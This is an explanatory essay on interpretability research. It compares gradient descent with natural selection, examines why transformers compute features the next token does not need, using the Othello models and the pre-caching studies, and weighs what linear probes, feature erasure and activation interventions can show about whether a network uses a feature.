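$$\Delta z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second trait rises by 0.1 although selection does not act on it. With a covariance of −0.5, it would fall by 0.1. A trait can also stay the same while selection acts on it. If $\beta$ is $(0.2, -0.1)$ and the covariance is 0.5, the second trait doesn't change, because selection against it cancels the effect of selection for the first. So whether a trait changes doesn't reliably show whether selection acts on it.

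The overlap formula for a gradient step takes the same form if the loss depends on the weights through a list of properties $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ By the chain rule,

$$\Delta z_i \approx \sum_j (\nabla z_i \cdot \nabla z_j)\left(-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\right)$$

| Term | In a population | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta z$ | Change in average traits over one generation | Change in one network's properties over one step |
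| $\beta$ | How fast log fitness rises with each trait | How fast the loss falls with each property, times the step size |
| Diagonal of $G$ | Heritable variation in a trait | Squared length of a property's gradient |
| Rest of $G$ | Heritable covariance of two traits | Inner product of two properties' gradients |

The earlier example with two weights lets us check the equation. Its loss depended only on $w_1$, and its other property was $q = 0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$. The inner products give a $G$ with 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and a step size of 0.5 gives $\beta = (0.5, 0)$. The equation then predicts that $w_1$ will rise by 0.5 and $q$ by 0.3, as they did. In Sober's terms, there was selection for $w_1$ but only selection of $q$.

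The resemblance is only formal. The entries of $G$ measure differences between individuals, so they would all be zero in a population of identical clones, and selection could change nothing until new mutations arose. A single network has no such variation, and its inner products come from how its properties depend on the same weights.

A trait can also be useful even if its entry in $\beta$ is zero. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe a model in which human brain size evolves as a by-product of selection on fertility. Survival is constant in the model and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, so brain size has no direct effect on fitness. But skills stored in the brain help the body get energy, which it uses to grow its tissues, including follicles. A larger brain can therefore help reproduction indirectly. $\beta$ doesn't include this effect because it holds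 the other traits fixed.

A sensible test for by-products has to count indirect effects. Otherwise every hidden feature in a network would be a by-product, since hidden features affect the loss only through the outputs. If indirect effects count, brain size in this model is probably not a by-product. Separately, the model may not describe how brain size actually evolved. Several of its parameters were chosen to match observed sizes, and its predicted path for *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

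### The tame foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, his team bred from the foxes that showed the least fear and aggression towards people. Within a few decades, many of the foxes wagged their tails and sought human contact. Some also had white patches, floppy ears or curly tails, although the team had selected only for tameness.

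Other domestic animals have similar traits, so the foxes became a standard example of by-products of selection. One proposed mechanism involves neural crest cells, which are cells in the embryo that contribute to pigment, cartilage and the adrenal glands. If selection for tameness weakened these cells, it could have changed coats and ears as well as stress responses.

In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. Some foxes there had spotted coats and were friendly to people decades before Belyaev began his experiment. Lord and colleagues concluded that researchers had overstated the experiment's results and the evidence that domestic animals share a common set of traits.

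Their history shows that selection for tameness didn't create the spots, but the spots could still be connected with tameness, since Lande's equation itself requires some existing variation. The important question is whether the selection made spots more common. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, reported in 1999 that about 12.4% of the tame foxes had a white star on the head, compared with 0.7% of other farmed foxes. The figures for floppy ears hardly differed, at 0.23% and 0.17%.

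Even the result for white stars could be partly due to chance, because a rare trait can become common in a small line descended from a few animals. Several tame lines, each compared with an unselected line from the same founders, would be much better evidence. The equivalent for networks is to check whether a feature exists before fine-tuning, and to repeat the training with and without the supposed cause. The "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o, for instance, existed before fine-tuning.

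### Where gradient descent differs from evolution

*From Toys to Games* criticises the picture of natural selection as a sieve that only sorts balls that already exist. The picture suits gradient descent even less. Ordinary training calculates a direction for every weight at once and changes a single network, with no population of competing networks to select from.

The difference matters if a network contains two identical parts and does badly whenever they disagree. Let each part be a single weight, $a$ or $b$, and let the loss be

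$$L = \tfrac12\left(\frac{a+b}{2} - 1\right)^2 + 4(a-b)^2$$

Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 0.5. A random mutation that raises only $a$ by 0.2 increases the loss to 0.565, so selection would remove it. Raising both weights by 0.2 would reduce the loss to 0.32, but if each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance, both will occur together only once in a trillion.

Gradient descent avoids this difficulty because it changes both weights at once. At the starting point, the penalty for disagreement has zero slope, and both entries of the gradient are −0.5. One step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 0.05 and lowers the loss to about 0.451. Further steps move them together towards 1. Duplication therefore protects these weights from large random mutations but not from gradient descent.

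The example depends on the size of the mutations. Raising $a$ alone by less than about 0.12 would still lower the loss, so evolution through small mutations could change the two weights in turn. The penalty must also be smooth, because there would be no gradient to follow at a sudden jump. Evolution and gradient descent both respond to local conditions without foresight, and Lande's equation shows how similar they can be. In it, $\beta$ is itself a gradient, and the population's average moves uphill in fitness, in a direction that $G$ modifies.

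Reinforcement learning also resembles natural selection in another way. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a simple learner that keeps a weight for each possible response and increases the weights of successful ones. The same process describes natural selection if we treat the weights as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness. Reinforcement learning therefore has a kind of population, made up of responses rather than networks. In a language model, however, all responses depend on shared network weights, so rewarding one response can change many others.

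### Is selective breeding a better comparison?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with natural selection to argue that AI developers will not get the goals they train for. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. Some critics reply that training is more like selective breeding, because developers choose the text, tasks and rewards much as breeders choose which animals mate. Dogs are an encouraging example because people bred them to live with humans, and most breeds rarely attack unprovoked.

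This better describes who sets the pressure, but not how the changes come about. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent calculates a correction from each batch of examples. Language models can also represent complex ideas that a dog's genome could hardly encode, such as what people want from an assistant. Both differences could make training more precise than breeding, although a model can represent what people want without being motivated to do it.

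Learning in the brain may resemble a model's training more closely, since the brain adjusts many connections during a single life. But evolution largely fixed what the brain finds rewarding, while developers can change a model's reward.

None of them removes the problem of by-products. Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, and Belyaev's foxes came from selective breeding too. Breeders can select only on what they observe. Dogs have never been able to overpower humanity, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about a system with abilities that no breeder had to test.

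### Three tests for a by-product

Researchers can save a network at every stage of training and retrain it from the same starting point, which biologists can seldom do with a species. This lets researchers ask three separate questions about a feature.

To test whether a feature helps lower the loss, researchers can remove or alter it, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure the loss. They need to repeat this at several stages of training, because a feature may help early and stop helping later. Gould and Lewontin made a similar point about *Tyrannosaurus*, whose small front legs came from the longer, working limbs of its ancestors. A use for the small legs would not explain why they shrank.

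Researchers can test whether a feature depends on a particular pressure by removing only the benefit that supposedly explains it and training again. If the feature still develops, that benefit was not necessary. Darwin used a natural version of this test when he considered whether skull sutures exist because they ease live birth. He noted that young birds have them too, although they hatch from eggs.

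Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024), in *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, apply similar reasoning to cancer, which is unusually rare in elephants. They propose that selection favoured the general upkeep of tissues and that low cancer rates were a by-product. Biologists often assume instead that the genes responsible for these low rates evolved to suppress tumours. But relatives of BRCA2, a human gene known for its role in breast cancer, also occur in plants and fungi, where they help with the cell divisions that precede reproduction. The genes' age supports the paper's account of their origin, though cancer could still have shaped them later in elephants.

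Researchers can check whether a by-product has since been put to use by comparing when it appeared with when the loss began to depend on it. In the subliminal learning experiment with handwritten digits, the teacher's loss never depended on its three spare outputs, so the changes in them were by-products. The student's training signal then came entirely from those by-products.

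## Why do language models compute features the next word does not need?

Pretraining scores only next-token predictions, but a language model's activations at a given token often contain more than what helps to predict the next one. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for the next token if an optimal predictor of that token could do without it. These features look like by-products, but some lower the loss in a less obvious way.

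### The Othello model

The best-studied example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of the squares played, without the board or the rules, and its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

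The model also represented the board. A probe recovered whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To check whether the model used this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions.

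Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the board is easy to read along fixed directions if the probe classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on the game all learned the board layout.

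In Othello, many discs have no effect on which moves are legal next, and models represent these discs less reliably. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, yet they frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. So we need to explain both why a model represents the irrelevant discs at all and why it represents them worse than the others.

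### Splitting the gradient

Rofin and colleagues answer both questions by tracing where the gradient comes from. The total loss is a sum over positions, $L = \sum_j L_j$, where $L_j$ is the loss on the prediction at position $j$. A transformer's attention layers let each position use activations from earlier positions, so the activations at one position can affect every later prediction. All positions also share the same weights.

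Choose one position $i$ and one layer, and call the activations there $r$. Now compute the gradient of each $L_j$ twice, first normally and then with $r$ treated as a constant, which blocks any gradient that would pass through it. Write the blocked version as $\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}$. The full gradient then splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{stop}} \\
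\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}\right) \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}
\end{aligned}$$

The blocked terms cancel when we add the three parts, which leaves the ordinary gradient.

In the sentence "Maria gave Tom the book, and he thanked her," a feature at "thanked" that marks the giver as a woman helps predict "her", so its gradient there is direct. At "Maria", a feature that marks the name as a woman's does little to predict "gave", but the model can use it later to predict "her", so its gradient there is pre-cached. If "Maria" is instead the signature at the very end of a letter, marking the name as a woman's cannot help any prediction. The feature still appears because the weights that compute it elsewhere also process this "Maria", so the gradient that produced it is entirely shared.

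A model with a single weight $w$ shows how the parts add up. Let the feature at each of two positions equal the weight, so $h_1 = w$ and $h_2 = w$, and let the losses be

$$L_1 = \tfrac12 (h_1 - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = \tfrac12 (h_1 + h_2 - 4)^2$$

If $w$ starts at 0, its gradient is −9. Of this, −1 is direct, −4 is pre-cached because the second prediction uses $h_1$, and −4 is shared because the same weight produces $h_2$. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 raises $h_1$ by 0.9.

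If we change the first prediction so that it no longer depends on $h_1$, the same step still raises $h_1$ by 0.8. The feature no longer helps the first prediction, but it lowers the total loss by improving the second. If the second prediction doesn't depend on $h_1$ either, its loss becomes $\tfrac12 (h_2 - 4)^2$. The step then raises $h_1$ by 0.4 even though no prediction uses it, so $h_1$ is a true by-product.

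Rofin and colleagues applied this to a trained model by taking the squared difference between a feature's current value and its value at the end of training. The overlap between the gradient of this difference and each part of the loss gradient measures that part's influence, meaning how far it moved the feature towards its final value. This uses the first-order formula with the squared difference as $q$. Summed over all steps, the three influences approximately account for the feature's whole development. The method requires two training runs because finding the feature's direction requires the finished model. The second run repeats the first with the same starting weights and data order.

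### Why a model would prepare features early

Computing a feature in advance can help a transformer because each prediction passes through a fixed number of layers. A later position can look back at the original tokens, but it may not have enough layers to do all the computation itself.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, designed a task in which it helps to compute features before they are needed. At each position, the model receives a random number and a switch. It must return the number if the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch is on.

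Wu and colleagues compared normal training with myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each prediction to the activations at earlier positions and so removes the incentive to compute features for later predictions. In one version of their task, the switch that makes a prediction depend on earlier sines was on only 1% of the time. The normally trained model had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic model 1.10, while always answering zero gives 1.26. Probes showed that the normal model computed the sine of each number as the number arrived, even though there was about a 90% chance that no later prediction would need it. A pre-cached feature can therefore be worth computing even if it usually goes unused, so whether it is a by-product depends on its use across the training data, not in a single example.

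Two contexts can also lead to the same prediction for the next word but different predictions for later words. Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and a reader starts at an unknown point. After either "01" or "10", the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the bit after that is always 0 if the reader saw "01", and is 1 three times out of four if the reader saw "10".

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers keep such distinctions. The data source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. An ideal reader of this source can be in 36 different states of knowledge, many of which give the same next prediction. Distances between the model's activations closely followed the distances between these states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but only loosely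 followed the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The researchers recovered the full pattern from all the layers combined but not from the final layer alone, which makes sense because later positions cannot use the final layer's activations.

### Removing one part at a time

Rofin and colleagues used two toy tasks to separate preparation from sharing. In both, the model first reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, the next ten tokens repeat whichever token was most common in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat whichever token most often followed "A".

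For Majority, the researchers tracked a feature for the most common token so far, and for Conditioned Majority, a feature for whether the preceding token was "A". Neither feature helps predict any of the first ten tokens, because those tokens are random.

Myopic training removed the pre-cached gradient. To limit sharing, the researchers used one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. They then measured how often each model correctly predicted the first token of the second half:

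| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 99% |
| Separate weights | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic with separate weights | 96% | 76% |

In Conditioned Majority, one attention layer has to mark the tokens that follow an "A" so that the next layer can count them. These marks don't help predict the next token anywhere in the first half. Only the pre-cached gradient trains the model to make them for later use, and removing it lowers accuracy by about 23 percentage points.

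In Majority, the model keeps a running count of the tokens, although it has little need for one because it can count them when the answer is required. The influence on this feature was mostly shared during the first half, then became mostly direct at the tenth token, where the model first needs the count. Probes found the weakest early representation of the count in the models with both restrictions, which still solved the task 96% of the time. The early running count is therefore the clearest candidate for a by-product in these experiments.

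For Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached influence clearly drove the feature with separate weights, but there was no clear pattern in the normally trained model. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the normally trained model had learned a less robust shortcut.

### Squares that do not affect the next move

They then trained their own, smaller Othello model. For each position in a game, they called a disc useful if flipping its colour would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient on the model's representation of the discs:

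| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero. This explains why the model represents them worse, and why Vafa and colleagues found boards that were wrong but had the right legal moves. The other two influences are positive, which explains why the model represents these discs at all. A disc that doesn't matter now may matter several moves later, so tracking it early can help. The model also tracks a square with the same weights whether or not the square currently matters.

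A myopic version of the model trained less stably, never reached the same performance and represented the board much worse. This is evidence that preparation plays a role. But the intervals come from a single training run, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and the results for individual positions were noisy. The intervals are good evidence about the direct part but weaker evidence about how the remainder divides between preparation and sharing.

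Which discs are useless also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, where players choose good moves and not just legal ones. The predictions of the model trained on random games depended almost entirely on the discs that made the predicted move legal, while the championship model's predictions also depended on many other discs. Predicting an expert's next move requires knowing more of the board than predicting a legal one.

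Even a model trained on random Othello games doesn't always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, their model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the full board. Few squares are empty by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. The model's representation of the board still had some effect, because altering it late in the game changed the predicted moves as expected.

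### Does ordinary text require preparation?

Wu and colleagues offered a different explanation for features that turn out to be useful later. The features that help most with the present prediction may be the same ones that help with future predictions. They called this the breadcrumbs hypothesis, because the model leaves useful traces even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

They tested it by training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on ordinary text. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the normally trained model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got most of the benefit of context from features it learned for immediate predictions.

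Preparing for later tokens also made the normal model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained another network solely to predict the next token, giving it the normal model's activations for earlier positions, and its loss was just 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, up to the largest tested, with 2.8 billion weights. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that larger models prepare more. However, these models began from normally trained checkpoints, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of undoing existing preparation.

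Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in small models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the normal models gave the correct token about twice the probability that the myopic models did. The two studies used different models, data and versions of myopic training. Attention uses two sets of weights to turn a position's activations into signals for later positions. Wu and colleagues let later predictions train those weights, while Rofin and colleagues did not. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from worse attention rather than missing features.

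In the story models, parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to recover from myopic models as from normal ones, and the influence on them was mainly direct. The exception was a token's position in the story, for which the pre-cached influence was greater than the direct one in the middle two of the four layers.

How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to find paths carried information about distant steps, even when their loss scored only the next token. On text generated by a formal grammar, the information mostly concerned the next few tokens. Preparing for later tokens can also make next-token predictions worse, as eventually happened in *LightMTP* (2026) with extra training to anticipate future tokens. The 0.02 difference in GPT-2 suggests that its ordinary training ended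 well before that point.

### Features in a large model

Repeating the training of a large model is expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a different method for Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. They took features found by a sparse autoencoder, set each one to zero at a token where it was highly active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their score divides the total change in later predictions by the change in the next one:

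$$Q = \frac{\text{change in later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

A high score suggests that a feature is pre-cached, and a low score suggests that it is direct. Features related to code and text structure were especially common at both extremes. One for class and method definitions scored above 13,000, while one for references to scripts and stylesheets scored 0.002. Rofin and colleagues suggest that code requires more preparation because a model must track its formal structure.

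The method approximates the balance of influences near the finished model and doesn't show what produced a feature earlier in training. Its derivation assumes that the model predicts its data perfectly and that the changes are small. A very high score may mostly reflect a tiny effect on the next token. The score also has no term for sharing.

Rofin and colleagues also used the Gemma experiments to test whether pre-cached features explain why future tokens can be predicted from a model's current activations. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to several places ahead, then checked which features contributed to its predictions. Features with higher scores tended to contribute less. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for this kind of look-ahead, but it doesn't show that preparation is unimportant. A model may prepare information, such as which tokens followed an "A", that becomes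 useful only after further computation, and a linear map from one position would miss that usefulness.

The 2026 results therefore allow for both of Wu and colleagues' explanations, sometimes in the same model, and let researchers ask which one applies to a particular feature. They also add a third explanation, circuit sharing. Comparing normal and myopic losses cannot detect it, because myopic models also use the same weights at every position and a feature that no prediction uses does not affect the loss.

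### How to identify a by-product

A large shared influence doesn't prove that a feature is a by-product, because Rofin and colleagues count influence as shared whenever it doesn't pass through the chosen activations. That includes gradients that train the model to prepare the same feature at other positions. In Othello, for example, the shared influence at move 20 can include the benefit of tracking a disc at move 24 for use at move 30.

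A feature produced by sharing can also become useful later in training. If the computation at move 25 begins to rely on a disc's representation at move 20, that representation lowers the loss, and a pre-cached gradient will start to reinforce it.

Researchers who remove a feature at one position to test whether it is a by-product need to measure every later prediction as well as the next one. Retraining without the pre-cached gradient then shows whether the model needed to prepare for later predictions to learn the task, as it did for Conditioned Majority. If the feature weakens when positions no longer share weights, but performance stays the same, weight sharing is the likely cause of the feature.

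A feature that passes these tests is a by-product only at the positions where nothing uses it. In the letter example, training selected *for* weights that recognise women's names, because this helps elsewhere. The same weights also respond to the signature, but in Sober's terms there was only selection *of* that response.

We can't tell from the Gemma analysis how common such cases are in large models. Before computing their scores, Rofin and colleagues excluded 1,819 of the 16,384 features because removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Some of these may be by-products at the tokens tested, but the test covered only about ten tokens after each removal, so it would have missed any later use.

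## Does finding a feature with a probe show that the network needs it?

Researchers found the Othello board with a probe, and probes supply much of the evidence that language models represent grammar, sentiment and truth. But a network may not use everything that a probe can read. Other tests can help show whether the network uses a particular feature, though they have weaknesses too.

### What a probe measures

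To train a linear probe, researchers freeze the network's weights and run it on inputs for which they know the feature's value, such as sentences labelled by tense. They record the activations $a_j$ at one layer for each input $j$. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $c$ that make $w \cdot a_j + c$ as close as possible to the feature's value $f_j$, by minimising

$$\sum_j (w \cdot a_j + c - f_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

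The last term, a ridge penalty, discourages large weights. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes it. For yes-or-no features, researchers usually fit a probe that outputs a probability. They normally measure accuracy on inputs that were not used to fit the probe.

A probe's accuracy measures how easily it can extract a feature from the activations, not how much information about the feature they contain. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the input that the input itself lacks. For example, four random bits fully determine whether their sum is odd, but a linear probe fitted to the bits can only guess. If a network has computed the answer, a linear probe may be able to read it from the activations. A probe with unlimited flexibility could compute the answer itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had done so.

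### Why a readable feature may be unnecessary

Suppose a network copies two inputs, each 0 or 1, into two hidden units, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, then outputs $3h_1$. A probe recovers $x_2$ perfectly from $h_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output. The feature was in the input, and training didn't remove it. Untrained networks also pass on many features of their inputs, because random weights scramble an input without destroying all its information.

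A feature can also be readable because it correlates with something the network needs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ match on 90% of inputs, a probe that sees only $h_1$ can predict $x_2$ with 90% accuracy.

Networks also keep features from earlier training. A language model fine-tuned to sort film reviews starts with everything it learned in pretraining, and probing it doesn't show which stage produced a feature. Within a single stage, a feature can appear at a position where nothing uses it because positions share weights, as with some of the Othello discs.

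Finally, the probe may have learned the task on its own. If the activations identify each word, a probe for parts of speech can memorise which words are nouns, even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a group. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate over this problem to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who raised it in 2019.

### Networks that could not use tense

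We can test whether a feature is readable only because it is useful by training a network on data where the feature cannot help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network classify them. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

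They trained networks on each restricted set, and others on random samples of the same size from the full data. Probes then tried to recover tense or number from the networks' representations of new sentences, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states:

| Feature | Pretrained word vectors, full data | Pretrained word vectors, restricted data | Random word vectors, full data | Random word vectors, restricted data |
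|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Restricting the data made almost no difference, at most 2.6 percentage points in the four designs that started from pretrained word vectors. Starting from random word vectors made a much larger difference, which means much of what the probes recovered came from earlier training on other text. But the probes still beat guessing, and did about equally well whether or not the feature could have helped. Memorised words don't explain this, because the key words in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

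Some pairs in the restricted sets probably did vary in tense or number, because the software that sorted the sentences agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 88–89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network read two strings of letters and decided whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In one version, they inserted a *c* at a random position in a random half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, and a classifier trained on its representations still detected whether a string contained a *c* with about 90% accuracy. Networks with smaller hidden layers solved the task just as well but retained less information about the *c*, so spare capacity may partly explain the result.

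The researchers then tried to remove the *c* from the representations while keeping performance high, because a network that can lose a feature without performing worse doesn't need it. They trained a second classifier to detect the *c*, and trained the network to fool this classifier while still solving the original task. The classifier did no better than guessing, and accuracy on the task stayed at almost 100%. But a new classifier trained on the same representations detected the *c* at least 94% of the time at every penalty strength they tried. The network had learned to fool one classifier without discarding the information, and the same could happen when a probe is used as a training signal.

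Removal sometimes worked better when the *c* correlated with something else. When the *c* appeared only in first strings that began with *a*, the weakest penalty reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy from 94% to 62%, but with some stronger penalties the accuracy was above 99%. A failed attempt to remove a feature is therefore not evidence that the network needs it.

### What training strengthens and weakens

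*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) measured how training changes features that a network already passes on before it is trained. In one set of images, objects varied in shape, texture and colour, and a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image network. In other images, many copies of a small letter formed a large one, and a probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing.

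Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to read with a probe, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other features became harder to read but stayed above chance. When two features predicted the label equally well, the network favoured the one that had been more readable before training, so it favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature sometimes became less readable than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label correctly. A feature's usefulness for the task therefore doesn't determine how strongly a network represents it.

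Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on 32 bits to report the value of one bit and whether the sum of four others was odd. Each answer had its own output, so the two features mattered equally, and the networks got both right on new inputs. But the single bit accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variation, the network still reported the single bit perfectly, but it could only guess whether the sum was odd until they kept at least four directions.

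The order of learning explained part of this difference, since training on the sum first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in its output tended to be stronger. These biases are not universal, since one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour even though it had learned colour first.

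A feature that accounts for little of the variation in a network's activations can still be essential. Lampinen and colleagues changed the activations along the direction for the sum and reversed all the network's answers about the sum without affecting those about the single bit. This took a smaller change than reversing the answers about the single bit. Researchers who look only at the directions with the most variation could therefore miss half of what such a network does.

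All these experiments used small networks trained for the purpose, and Ravichander and colleagues' networks predate the widespread use of transformers for this task. The experiments show that a feature's readability and strength don't always match how much the network uses it, but not how often this happens in current language models.

### Untrained baselines and control tasks

The simplest check is to train the same probe on a network with the same design but random weights. In the Othello study, the probe did far worse on the untrained network. A gap like this shows that training made the feature easier to read, but not that the network uses it. Without a gap, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training produced the feature, but the network may still need it. For example, a network that classifies colours depends on colour, even though a probe could read colour perfectly before training.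 For a fine-tuned model, the pretrained model is a better baseline than random weights, because it separates what fine-tuning added from what was already there.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test whether a probe has memorised its answers. Researchers give each word a random label, in the same proportions as the real labels, and train a second probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising them. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. For example, a probe that scores 95% on parts of speech, against 60% on the control task, would have a selectivity of 35 points. High selectivity shows that memorising words doesn't explain the probe's success. If selectivity is low, the probe may be too flexible for its accuracy to reveal much, though a simpler probe might still find the feature. Selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

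In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the next-token loss's sensitivity to changes in the activations lay along the probe's directions, for 12 linguistic concepts in two Pythia models. In the model with a billion weights, this share was greater for real concepts than for control tasks in 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps, and in about 90% from step 64 onwards. Concepts that a probe can read therefore tend to lie along directions that affect the loss. But other features that affect the loss may lie along the same directions, so this doesn't show that the model uses the concepts themselves.

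### Erasing the feature

A more direct test is to remove the feature from the activations, run the rest of the network and measure how much worse it performs. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. Removing any direction can hurt performance, so researchers also remove random directions and compare the results.

Even if erasing a feature doesn't reduce performance, the network may still need it. Suppose a network stores the same bit in two hidden units and outputs the larger of the two. Setting one unit to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the other still holds the bit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result. If the new probe still finds the feature, the erasure was incomplete. If it finds nothing and performance is unchanged, that is good evidence that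 the network does not need the feature in linear form at that layer. The network may still use an encoding that a linear probe cannot read.

If removing a feature's directions lowers performance more than removing random directions does, something in those directions mattered, but not necessarily the feature. For example, in the network that outputs $3h_1$, a linear probe can partly read $x_2$ from $h_1$ when the inputs match 90% of the time. Erasing every linear trace of $x_2$ therefore also alters $h_1$, which changes the output even though the network never used $x_2$.

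The result also depends on the erasure method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares an older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds, with two more precise ones. In two out of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the older method, so those results could not show that the feature mattered. This did not happen with the newer methods. Performance also recovered better with the newer methods when the researchers gave the erased information back to the model, which suggests that these methods had removed less other information.

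### Changing the activations

Researchers can also change a feature's value and check whether the output changes accordingly. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy one component of the source's activations into the base's. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the change is

$$\Delta a = \left(v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}}\right) v$$

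Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used this to test probes for birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and examined the next digit, which gives the decade. If they copy the right direction from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s, the model's answer should move towards the 1980s. They compared two probes with a direction chosen directly for its effect on the answer:

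| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction chosen for its effect | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Intervening along the direction of the probe that fitted the birth years best had no effect on the answer, since the second error was 13.7 with or without the intervention. Intervening along the other two directions roughly halved that error.

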